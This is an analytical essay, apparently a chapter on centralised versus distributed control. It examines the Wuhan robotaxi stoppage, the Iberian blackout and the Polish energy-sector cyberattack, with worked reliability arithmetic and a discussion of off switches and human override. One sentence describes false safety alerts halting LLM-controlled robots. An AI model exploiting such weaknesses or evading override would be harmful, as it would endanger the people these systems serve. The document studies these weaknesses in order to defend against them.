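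The cars stopped without pulling over, leaving some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spoke to Wang Zhen for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer. After half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded.

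Other passengers had mixed results when they called for help. One got through on the SOS button in under 20 seconds, was offered a refund and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said that the system kept cutting off the emergency calls, and rang customer service more than 20 times before anybody answered, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A customer service representative told a City News Service reporter that they knew of no widespread malfunction and asked for a vehicle number, according to *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. At least some staff were still handling the mass failure as separate breakdowns.

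### The official finding and the conjectures

The only official finding is a preliminary judgement of "system failure" in the police notice of 1 April. That term could cover a crashed server, a bad software update, a network fault or much else. The next day an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. But as of late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not done so. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), dated 27 November, mentions only an "abnormal" stoppage of many cars.

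Much of the press has nevertheless attributed the stoppage to a failure of the cloud service, the remote servers that the cars communicate with. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, conjectured to Wang Zhen that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. By July, iFeng was stating as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had stopped because they lost their link to the cloud.

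The conjecture is plausible. Apollo Go's staff and the voice message in Lu's car attributed the problem to the network. Some SOS calls got through, so the phone network cannot have failed completely, and Lu's car eventually moved, so the driving equipment cannot have failed completely in every car. But a message on another car's screen attributed the problem to the "driving system", and call-centre staff may have known little more than the passengers did. A faulty command or update that reached many cars at once would have looked much the same to passengers.

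### Common-cause failure in numbers

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, independently of the others. On average, one car will break down each day. The worst day in three years will probably have five or six breakdowns.

Now suppose that the cars never break down, but all of them depend on one shared service that fails on one day in 1,000. The average is still one stopped car a day, but all 1,000 cars stop on the same day and none stop on the other 999.

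| | Independent faults | One shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars stopped per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which no car stops | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that at least 10 cars stop on a given day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that at least 100 cars stop on a given day | Less than 10⁻¹⁶⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The Wuhan cars almost certainly all stopped for the same reason, because a hundred independent breakdowns in one evening would be very unlikely. Nobody has published what that reason was.

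A company that planned for the average would hire one recovery crew for either fleet. If a crew needs an hour to clear a car, it can easily handle the independent faults. But if the shared service fails, even ten crews would need 100 hours to clear the cars.

Average safety figures can hide the same difference. Baidu's chief executive said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to the headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026). This could be true even of a fleet that stops all at once, because a stoppage that injures nobody may hardly affect the figure.

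### How separate cars come to depend on one point

A robotaxi steers and brakes using its own sensors and computers, but like the other cars in its fleet, it typically relies on the company's servers for bookings, map updates and remote help, and on a mobile network to reach them. Losing these services does not necessarily stop the car at once. It can finish a trip without a new booking, and on an ordinary road it can usually manage for a few minutes without help.

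A fleet has a single point of failure if its cars are programmed to stop whenever they lose contact with the company's servers. The rule makes sense because the company cannot stop or redirect a car it cannot reach. For example, the servers might send each car a short message, called a heartbeat, every second, and the car might stop if none arrives for ten seconds, so that no car drives for long beyond human control. But if the servers crash, every car stops, even though each one controls its own driving. Baidu has not disclosed whether Apollo Go's cars worked this way.

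Under such a rule, improving the cars themselves reduces stops less than one might expect. Suppose that each car has a one in 1,000 chance per day of an onboard fault and a one in 1,000 chance of losing the shared service, for a total of about two in 1,000. If engineers make the onboard equipment 100 times more reliable, the total falls only to about 1.01 in 1,000. About 99 per cent of the remaining stops would come from losing the shared service, which halts the whole fleet at once.

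### What a car should do when it loses contact

The cars in the middle lanes had stopped without reaching a safe state. Other drivers could hit them, and Lu thought it too dangerous to get out. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If they could have done so, stopping in the lane also fell short of the "expected" minimal risk condition.

Whether a car that loses contact should stop at once or drive to an exit depends on how dangerous it is to drive without contact and how long the car would otherwise stand in the road. Suppose a car on an elevated road is two minutes from an exit and would wait 100 minutes for help if it stopped in its lane. Stopping at once is safer only if a minute of driving without contact is more than 50 times as dangerous as a minute of standing in traffic. That may be true if the car's sensors or driving software have failed, but it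 is hard to believe if the car has lost only its link to the servers.

A car can detect that messages have stopped arriving, but often not why. It may be in a tunnel, the servers may have crashed, or somebody may be jamming the signal. A reasonable rule would therefore take account of both the length of the silence and the car's own condition:

- For the first few seconds, the car drives on, because short gaps in coverage are common.
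- If contact does not return, it accepts no new trips and heads for the nearest place where it can stop clear of traffic.
- It stops in its lane only if its own faults, or the road ahead, prevent it from reaching such a place.

Waymo's cars already follow a similar rule. However, nobody can stop such a car remotely in the meantime, and an attacker could exploit this by jamming the signal. A time limit and a manual override for people at the scene would reduce the risk.

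A rule that is safe for one car may not be safe for a hundred. One stopped car blocks a lane, but a hundred can also block the police and recovery crews on their way to help. Pulling over can also fail if every car heads for the same lay-by. Designers therefore need to test the rule on the whole fleet at once.

### The reply from central control

A defender of central control can reply that the problem is that the service is badly protected, not that the cars share it. A company can run a second copy of the service in another building and switch to it when the first fails. If each copy fails independently on one day in 1,000, both fail on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years.

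Two copies are rarely that independent, because they usually run the same program and may share a network or a team of engineers. If one failure in ten affects both copies, both will be down about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. That is ten times better than a single copy, but 100 times worse than first calculated. An industry analyst told Wang Zhen that companies need to reassess their backups at every layer, including the systems in the car, the servers and the links between them.

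Central control also makes repairs easier. If 1,000 cars run the same program, engineers can correct a fault once and send the correction to all of them overnight, instead of finding and correcting faults in 1,000 different programs. But a faulty update can spread just as widely, as can a flaw in a language model that many software agents share. A careful company would therefore update ten cars first, then 100, then the rest. Engineers also cannot send a repair to a car that has lost contact, so the car must already have the rule for that situation on board.

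The company could also divide the fleet into ten groups of 100 cars, each with its own copy of the service. If each copy still fails on one day in 1,000, some group stops about once every 100 days, but all 1,000 cars stop at once only if all ten copies fail at the same time. The average remains one stopped car a day. A city might well prefer several small stoppages to one large one, because its police and recovery crews can cope with the small ones.

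### China's suspension of new permits

Apollo Go suspended its rides throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, China stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start pilot projects or expand into new cities. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify its account (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide.

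The freeze seems to have lasted between two and three months. Gioino (2026) dated its start to a few weeks after the stoppage. The Star reported that the nationwide review ended in late June and that some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first permits went to Momenta, which announced on 21 July that it could test robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reported that by late October the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou.

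Apollo Go took longer to return to Wuhan. Wang Tiemei (2026) reports in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that it was operating again in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou by late June. Passengers in three Wuhan districts could reportedly book rides again in early August. In November, however, Huxiu reported that local authorities were still describing road tests to prepare for commercial service's return in batches. By September, Baidu had not disclosed what it had changed.

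The most lasting requirement is GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The draft that officials completed in June allowed remote assistance, but Wang Tiemei reported that the driving system must not depend on it to drive. If communication is unstable or the assistance fails, the car must handle the situation with its own systems, for example by stopping safely. Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told Tang (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 4 car should aim to stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic.

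Work on the standard began in 2025, according to CCTV News' *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), so it was not simply a reaction to Wuhan. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that draft rules in February 2026, weeks before the stoppage, already called for Level 3 cars to move out of the way of traffic if the driver did not take over. Such requirements would reduce the harm when a shared service fails, by getting each car out of the road, but they would not make it fail less often.

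### Effect on the premises

Whatever the investigation finds, the stoppage is strong evidence against D1, the premise that separate decision-makers fail independently. If a shared service caused it, the stoppage also supports the worry behind D4, that a central fault does more damage than a fault in one car. A distributed fleet is protected from a central fault only if its cars can reach a safe place without the shared service.

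The case weakens H4, since stopping left passengers in live traffic. H2 held for the passengers, who noticed at once that something was wrong, but an off switch couldn't help them because their cars had already stopped. They needed somebody to move the cars, and for some that took nearly two hours. As for C3, a fleet that depends on one service is easy to stop, but many of the cars in Wuhan stopped although nobody is known to have intended it.

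## The Iberian blackout, where local protections acted without coordination

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply about 90 seconds after power plants in Spain began disconnecting from the grid. The plants disconnected in stages, unlike the robotaxis in Wuhan, which all stopped at about the same time. Automatic devices at the plants responded to the voltage they measured locally, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

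*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that the blackout affected 55 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever to result from excessive voltage.

### Three layers of control

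A grid must match supply to demand at every moment. If a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 hertz (cycles per second), and three layers of control respond.

After a loss of supply, generators across continental Europe raise their output within seconds, each in proportion to the fall in frequency it measures, without exchanging messages. Together they hold 3,000 MW in reserve, all of which they use if the frequency falls by 0.2 Hz, so after a loss of 1,500 MW the frequency settles about 0.1 Hz low. Over the next few minutes, a central computer in each control area calculates the area's shortfall and signals selected plants to make it up. Human operators then order further changes, which frees the automatic reserves for the next failure.

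Voltage control has similar layers, but Spain had little between fast local control and slow manual control. Conventional power stations have regulators that respond in a few hundred milliseconds. Some countries, such as France and Italy, also have regional computers that coordinate these regulators. In Spain, large conventional plants calculated their own contribution from a formula, most wind and solar plants did not respond to voltage, and operators made larger corrections by hand.

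### Why a plant disconnects itself

Coils and motors store energy in magnetic fields and return it twice in every cycle of the current. Capacitors do the same with electric fields, at the opposite moments. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in MVAr. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Bialek explains that reactive power cannot travel far without causing large voltage differences, so each region has to manage its own.

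A transmission line produces a fairly steady amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more than it absorbs, which pushes the voltage up. Suppose a line produces 60 MVAr and absorbs 80 when heavily loaded, for a net absorption of 20. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, or 20 MVAr, and becomes a net producer of 40.

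Excessive voltage can damage insulation and electronics, so plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage passes a threshold. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, while Portugal allowed only 420 kV. Spain's higher limit left little room between the maximum permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants would disconnect.

### The half-hour before the collapse

At 12:03, power and voltage on the Iberian grid began swinging 0.63 times a second. Investigators traced the swings to the electronic controls of a renewable plant. At 12:19, a slower oscillation began, in which generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds. The flow between Spain and France varied by 1,480 MW from peak to trough, according to *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026).

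Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission grid, followed a protocol they had agreed with their French counterparts. Their measures stopped the oscillations by about 12:22, but most also raised the voltage.

| Measure | How it helped with the oscillations | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting lines | Strengthened the network | Raised it, because the other lines carried less current |
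| Cutting exports to France | Reduced the flow over long distances | Raised it, for the same reason |
| Disconnecting reactors (large coils) | Restored voltage that had dipped during the swings | Raised it, by removing absorption |
| Setting the direct-current link with France to a fixed flow | Improved damping | No direct effect |

Bialek counts 10 reconnected lines, while Rouco and *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) give 11. Operators often switch lines off to keep the voltage down. Rouco calculates that 35 per cent of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain was out of service at 9 a.m., partly for this reason. The disconnected lines helped limit the voltage but worsened the oscillations.

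*The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026) reports that operators also ordered another conventional power station to start. It needed 90 minutes, and the grid collapsed well before then.

At 12:32, voltages on the 400 kV grid were below 420 kV and the oscillations were small. The grid seemed to have recovered.

### The last 90 seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. Small wind and solar generators totalling 208 MW disconnect for unknown reasons. |
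| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of wind and solar power. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems cut off customers to reduce demand. |
| 12:33:21 | Protective devices open the alternating-current lines to France. |
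| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, which was still exporting power, disconnects. |

The blackout cut off all demand still connected in both countries: 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Portugal's operator had restored supply by 12:22 a.m. the next day, after about 12 hours. In Spain, restoration was practically complete by 4 a.m., after nearly 16 hours.

The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 12:33:17 group disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that plant owners had no fault recordings to provide and that imprecise clocks made the order of some events uncertain. The general mechanism is much better established than each plant's role in it.

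### How protecting one plant endangered the next

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500 MW reduction in output before the first large disconnection removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, and it rose further because the lines were carrying less power.

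Albustami and Taha compare the rise in voltage at a relay with the margin the relay has left. Leaving out transformers and time delays, the ratio is

K = S × Q / h.

Q is the reactive power that a plant stops absorbing when it disconnects, S is the voltage rise at the relay for each MVAr lost, and h is the gap between the present voltage and the relay's threshold. If K reaches 1, the second plant disconnects too.

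Suppose five plants each absorb 150 MVAr, and each MVAr of absorption lost raises the voltage by 0.02 kV, so every disconnection adds 3 kV. A small disturbance raises the voltage from 418 kV to 421 kV.

| Plant | Threshold (kV) | Voltage when it disconnects (kV) | Voltage afterwards (kV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 421 | 424 |
| B | 423 | 424 | 427 |
| C | 426 | 427 | 430 |
| D | 429 | 430 | 433 |
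| E | 432 | 433 | 436 |

Each relay protected its own plant, but together the disconnections pushed the voltage above 435 kV. If plant A's threshold had been 435 kV, the voltage would have stayed at 421 kV and no plant would have disconnected. A single badly chosen setting can therefore start a cascade among plants that would otherwise have stayed connected.

The real relays were harder to coordinate because many measured the voltage inside the plant or on a shared local network. The 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kV, well within Spain's limit. But a transformer set to convert 400 kV to 235 kV, for example, would convert 417.9 kV to about 245.5 kV, just above the 245 kV limit on Spain's lower-voltage transmission grid. Transformers can adjust this ratio, but typically only after a delay of 30 seconds or more.

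Another automatic defence, cutting off customers, made the problem worse. That is the right response when there is too little generation, but here it reduced the load on the lines and disconnected equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Bialek notes, however, that blocking this defence would not have prevented the blackout.

The same mechanism can occur outside Spain. Three weeks later, North Macedonia had a blackout after its grid voltage exceeded 420 kV and every transformer between its 400 kV and 110 kV networks disconnected, according to ENTSO-E (2026).

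### Too much local control, or too little?

Defenders of central control can cite the blackout as an example of what happens when hundreds of owners choose their own settings. At least ten disconnections did not comply with the applicable requirements, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Many plants also shared private connections to the grid, so an overvoltage at one connection could disconnect every plant on it. Morão notes that Red Eléctrica had no live measurements from these shared connections and treated the plants as independent when it assessed the grid's security.

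Portugal provides the best comparison. Its grid operator sends live voltage or reactive-power targets to renewable plants above 1 MW, whereas Spain's operator emailed instructions that plants had several days to carry out. No Portuguese plant disconnected until 12:33:18, when Spain had already lost about 2,500 MW. This suggests that Portugal's system works, but Morão goes too far in treating it as proof, because Portugal also had a lower voltage limit and the trouble began in south-western Spain, where solar plants were concentrated. Portugal's arrangement is hybrid control, because the centre sets a target and each plant's electronics maintain it. Such targets need a communication link, which an attacker can cut, as later happened to Polish wind and solar farms.

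The central operators had also helped create the danger. Rouco simulated the grid at 12:30 and found that it could lose 1,268 MW of generation before the voltage collapsed at a substation near Seville. If the operators had reversed their switching of lines and reactors, that margin would have risen to 2,964 MW, though this would have been safe only if the oscillations had not returned. With the power stations that ran two days later, when five gas-fired units were connected in the southern region of Andalusia, the margin would have been 2,758 MW. Endesa and Iberdrola, two power companies with an interest in blaming the grid operator, commissioned Rouco's study.

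Red Eléctrica insists that it "did not fail" (Enlit, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, 2026). The panel did not assign liability. Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and the large power companies in April 2026, and Bialek reported no results by August.

Human override could not have stopped the cascade once it had begun. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and the panel found manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

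The operators' best chance to intervene was in the ten minutes between the end of the oscillations and the first disconnections. They could have reconnected reactors then, but the voltages they saw were within limits, and they could not see how close many relays were to tripping.

More local control of the right kind would also have helped. The renewable plants' electronics can respond to voltage within tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but this ability went unused under the Spanish rules, so in effect a plant could respond to high voltage only by disconnecting. Morão estimates that part of the available equipment could have absorbed about 2,000 MVAr, some 12 times the absorption lost in the Granada disconnection. Some conventional power stations that were supposed to control voltage also absorbed less than the formula required, and Spain had no working penalty for this.

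Nor did every local protection do harm. The devices that opened the lines to France kept the collapse from spreading across Europe.

### What the panel recommended

The panel made 23 recommendations, by the count in PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Digital Substation counts 21. The main ones on voltage, protection and small generators combine local action with central coordination:

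- Plants should control voltage actively whenever possible, and grid operators should explore central or regional voltage regulation, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). Spain should give up its wider voltage range, and operators should examine switching reactors automatically.
- Grid operators should check that protection settings fit together, including the thresholds, the delays and the place where each relay measures the voltage. A shared transformer should not disconnect before the plants behind it need it to.
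- Small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, should stay connected through brief rises in voltage. Local network companies could not see the output of generators below 1 MW in real time, so the panel also called for better monitoring and exchange of data.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the necessary technology as already available. Approval of new rules took longer. Spain's voltage rules dated from 2000, and a revision had been pending for four years when the blackout occurred. The new procedure, which lets renewable plants help control voltage, was fully in force on 17 March 2026, three days before the panel published its final report.

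### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems need both decentralised and central authority. Failures in a complex system combine in ways that nobody planned for or can easily see, so the people closest to the trouble need authority to investigate and improvise. Tightly coupled systems favour central authority because events follow one another quickly, with little slack, and everybody has to carry out a prepared response at once. Perrow thought that an organisation could not do both, so systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will occasionally have serious accidents however well people run them.

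Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled systems with fairly simple interactions, which suit central control. The Iberian blackout suggests this no longer holds. Bialek attributes the blackout to an unexpected interaction between oscillations and voltage, and warns that engineers still do not fully understand how thousands of software-controlled inverters, which connect solar panels and wind turbines to the grid, behave together.

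Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous operations with few accidents, replied that authority can shift as conditions change. La Porte and Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), drew on studies of air traffic control, aircraft carriers and PG&E's electricity grid in California. These organisations followed a conventional hierarchy in quiet periods. When work became intense, authority passed to the people with the relevant skill, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor on a carrier can halt a landing. In certain emergencies, everybody switched to rehearsed roles.

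The psychologist Karl Weick explained that an organisation can let people decide separately without chaos if it first trains them all centrally in the same assumptions, because their decisions will then tend to be compatible. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less optimistic. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and found that even a highly disciplined organisation had come closer to disaster than its record suggested.

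The reply transfers only partly to the Spanish grid. A carrier crew trains together under one command, while the Spanish plants belonged to separate companies, some of which did not know the settings on their own shared connection. Authority also cannot move from person to person within a second. But engineers can coordinate thresholds and responses centrally beforehand, test them together and leave each device to act by itself. Collision avoidance between aircraft already works this way, because every TCAS unit follows the same logic and every crew must obey it. This solves only the part of Perrow's dilemma that engineers can foresee, since a new interaction, such as the one in Spain, can cause rules that work well together for known interactions to fail.

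### AI in the control room

The relays that disconnected the Spanish plants compared a measurement with a threshold, which does not require AI. Grid operators have brought machine learning into control rooms mainly to advise people. Britain's grid operator, for example, has used solar forecasts that the non-profit Open Climate Fix makes from satellite images of clouds. Control-room staff can override a forecast or a suggested action by not following it.

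RTE, the French grid operator, has run a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, in which software agents operate a simulated grid. A 2021 version required agents to warn a human before they got into difficulty. Each agent had a limited budget of the human's attention, so it could not raise the alarm constantly. San Francisco's driverless cars had no such limit, and their requests overwhelmed the people who answered them.

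Operators have much less power over the fast automatic layers. They can choose settings in advance or ask a plant's owner to change them, but they cannot stop a relay that acts in a fraction of a second. An AI that controlled voltage at that speed would be equally hard to override. A person could switch it off between emergencies or limit what it may do, but could not review each action beforehand.

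Software can be more useful to a human in the minutes before a cascade. Albustami and Taha's method uses a conventional grid model, not machine learning, to predict which relays a disturbance would trigger and to search for fast corrections. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the relays' response time. It needs the relays' settings and the voltages they measure, or reliable bounds on them. Without such data it does not classify a plant as safe, which would have been a useful warning on 28 April.

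### Effect on the premises

The blackout is the strongest evidence so far against D3, the premise that distributed control loses little coordination. It also weakens D1, because the plants shared connections and a rising voltage, and D4, because one disconnection endangered plants elsewhere. D2 holds in a limited sense, since each relay had fresher information than the control room, but only about its own plant.

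For human override, the blackout counts against H2, because operators did not recognise the danger at 12:32, and against H3, because nobody could have acted in the final seconds. It also weakens H4, because a relay is an automatic off switch, and stopping a plant to protect it was dangerous for the grid.

The blackout gives some support to C1, because only someone who could see the whole grid, including the plants' own relays, could have known how small the margin was. But the operators had the widest view available and still raised the voltage while damping the oscillations. The case favours central coordination of the settings and fast local control within them, with humans exercising their authority mostly before the emergency.

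## The attack on Polish wind and solar farms, which cut remote control but not generation

On 29 December 2025, attackers cut communication links at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. The links were like those that Portugal's grid operator uses. The farms kept generating, but the grid operators could no longer monitor or control them.

The attackers also struck two combined heat and power plants during frost and snowstorms, but customers did not lose heat or electricity. In January 2026, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the Polish national response team, likened the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction. In July, Britain and EU member states blamed a unit of the FSB, a Russian security service, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*.

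### What the farms lost and what they kept

Each farm's turbines or solar panels feed a substation, which raises the voltage to 110 kV and passes the power to the local grid. These substations usually have no staff on site. A device called a remote terminal unit sends measurements to the company that runs the local grid and receives commands from that company.

The attackers disabled the remote terminal units. Generation continued because turbines and solar inverters have their own controls and do not need constant commands from the grid operator. But the operator "could not control or monitor them by their intended design", according to an alert from the US cyber agency CISA, quoted by CyberScoop.

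Local control kept the farms generating without the remote link, but it would not necessarily have protected them from an intruder on site. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, and in two cases they disabled protective relays. The farms may have kept running partly because the attackers did not try to stop them.

CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. The UK government said the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, but did not explain this estimate. The figure is close to the number of customers who get heat from the larger of the two heat and power plants, so it may refer to that plant rather than the farms.

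Because the link was broken, the operators also could not have ordered the farms to shut down or reduce the voltage if it had risen as it did in Spain. They might have disconnected a farm from the grid's side, which is cruder, or sent a technician, which is slower. No such emergency arose, so the attack does not show how much the missing override mattered.

### A stop function in the attackers' hands

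At the larger heat and power plant, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data. At the smaller one, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) reports that the attackers switched industrial controllers to STOP mode at about 7 a.m. and set a password so that staff could not restart them.

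Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and plant staff first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still active in the plant's network, staff began recovery work. They reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of their programs, which kept the outage short but erased records that investigators later needed. Accepting that loss was reasonable in midwinter, and the quick recovery was possible only because people were on site and had the backups.

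### Whether a machine should carry on without its link

A cyberattack on a satellite network had caused a larger loss of remote control in February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine. The German manufacturer Enercon told The Stack that it could no longer monitor or control 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. They kept running in automatic mode. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks later, Enercon had reconnected more than 95 per cent of them, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022).

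If those turbines had been running at 30 per cent of capacity and had been programmed to stop whenever they lost contact, Europe would have lost 3,300 MW at once, more than the 3,000 MW that generators on the continent hold in automatic reserve. Under such a rule, anyone who can cut the link can shut the turbines down, even if they cannot send a valid command.

If turbines keep running after they lose contact, the operator has to send somebody to each site to stop them. A compromise, as with driverless cars, is to let them run without contact for a limited time. A one-week limit would have stopped every turbine still out of contact on 3 March 2022, so the limit needs to allow for how long repairs take. A wind turbine can safely run without contact for much longer than a car, because it stays in one place and has relays to protect it.

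### Who else can use the switch

A remote off switch works for anyone who can send it a valid command, including an attacker. *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, examines this risk in smart electricity meters. Energy companies wanted a remote switch mainly to move customers who did not pay their bills to prepayment without court orders and home visits.

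Anderson and Fuloria warned that an attacker who took over the control centre could cut off power to tens of millions of homes. The attacker could also change the meters' cryptographic keys so that the companies could not turn it back on. A software error could cause similar damage without any attacker.

Some commands work as off switches even though they aren't called that. One of Anderson and Fuloria's examples is a command that sets a prepayment customer's tariff so high that the credit runs out almost immediately. Software updates can have the same effect, since someone who can replace a machine's program can usually stop the machine from working.

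Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested this possibility in 2025 with two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain, according to its *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The older bus, from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive updates remotely. The new one, from the Chinese maker Yutong, could, and Yutong had access to the control system for its battery and power supply over the mobile network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The bus's human driver could not do much if the power were cut.

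Ruter operates about 300 Yutong buses, according to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*. Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off, whereas Ruter said only that it could do so "in theory". Ruter's statement does not describe anyone stopping a bus this way.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that updates need the operator's approval and do not affect the vehicle's control systems. The claim about control systems is hard to reconcile with what Ruter found. The approval procedure gives little protection if somebody who takes over the update system can bypass it.

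An attacker may not need access to the controls, because false safety alerts can halt robots run by language models. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that instructing the models to distrust such alerts also weakened their response to real hazards.

### Why the number of machines matters

The damage from a stolen switch can grow faster than the number of machines it stops. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, modelled what happens when an attacker disables many cars at once. On a two-lane road, a stopped car in one lane blocks all traffic only if there is a stopped car close beside it in the other lane. With k stopped cars in each lane, there are k² pairs that could form such a block, so the chance that at least one does is

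P = 1 − (1 − q)^(k²), where q = (s/L)(2 − s/L).

L is the length of the road, and s is the minimum distance between two stopped cars that lets another car pass between them. The researchers set s at 14 metres. On a one-kilometre road, q is about 0.028. Six stopped cars per lane have a 64 per cent chance of blocking the road, compared with 22 per cent for three per lane.

In the model of Manhattan, more than 95 per cent of streets stayed open when there were fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars on the island. The street network broke into separate pieces at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane. In one simulation, even 2,500 disabled cars blocked over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

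Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing vehicles among separate networks. Suppose a company splits its fleet into equal groups, each with its own stop command, and a thief can steal one command. More groups give thieves more targets, so the last column shows the chance of a blocked road multiplied by the number of groups.

| Groups | Cars stopped per lane | Chance that the road is blocked | Chance × number of groups |
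|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 3 | 22% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6% | 25% |

Splitting the fleet reduces the risk even though it creates more targets. The gain disappears if one break-in gives access to every group, for example because they share a password or an update server. After the Polish attacks, CERT Polska recommended stopping devices on a grid operator's private network from communicating with one another unless they need to.

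### What the remedies cost in speed

A switch on each machine is hard to abuse on a large scale, but it is also slow for the owners to use. If five crews each need 90 minutes per farm, including the drive, they take nine hours to stop 30 farms.

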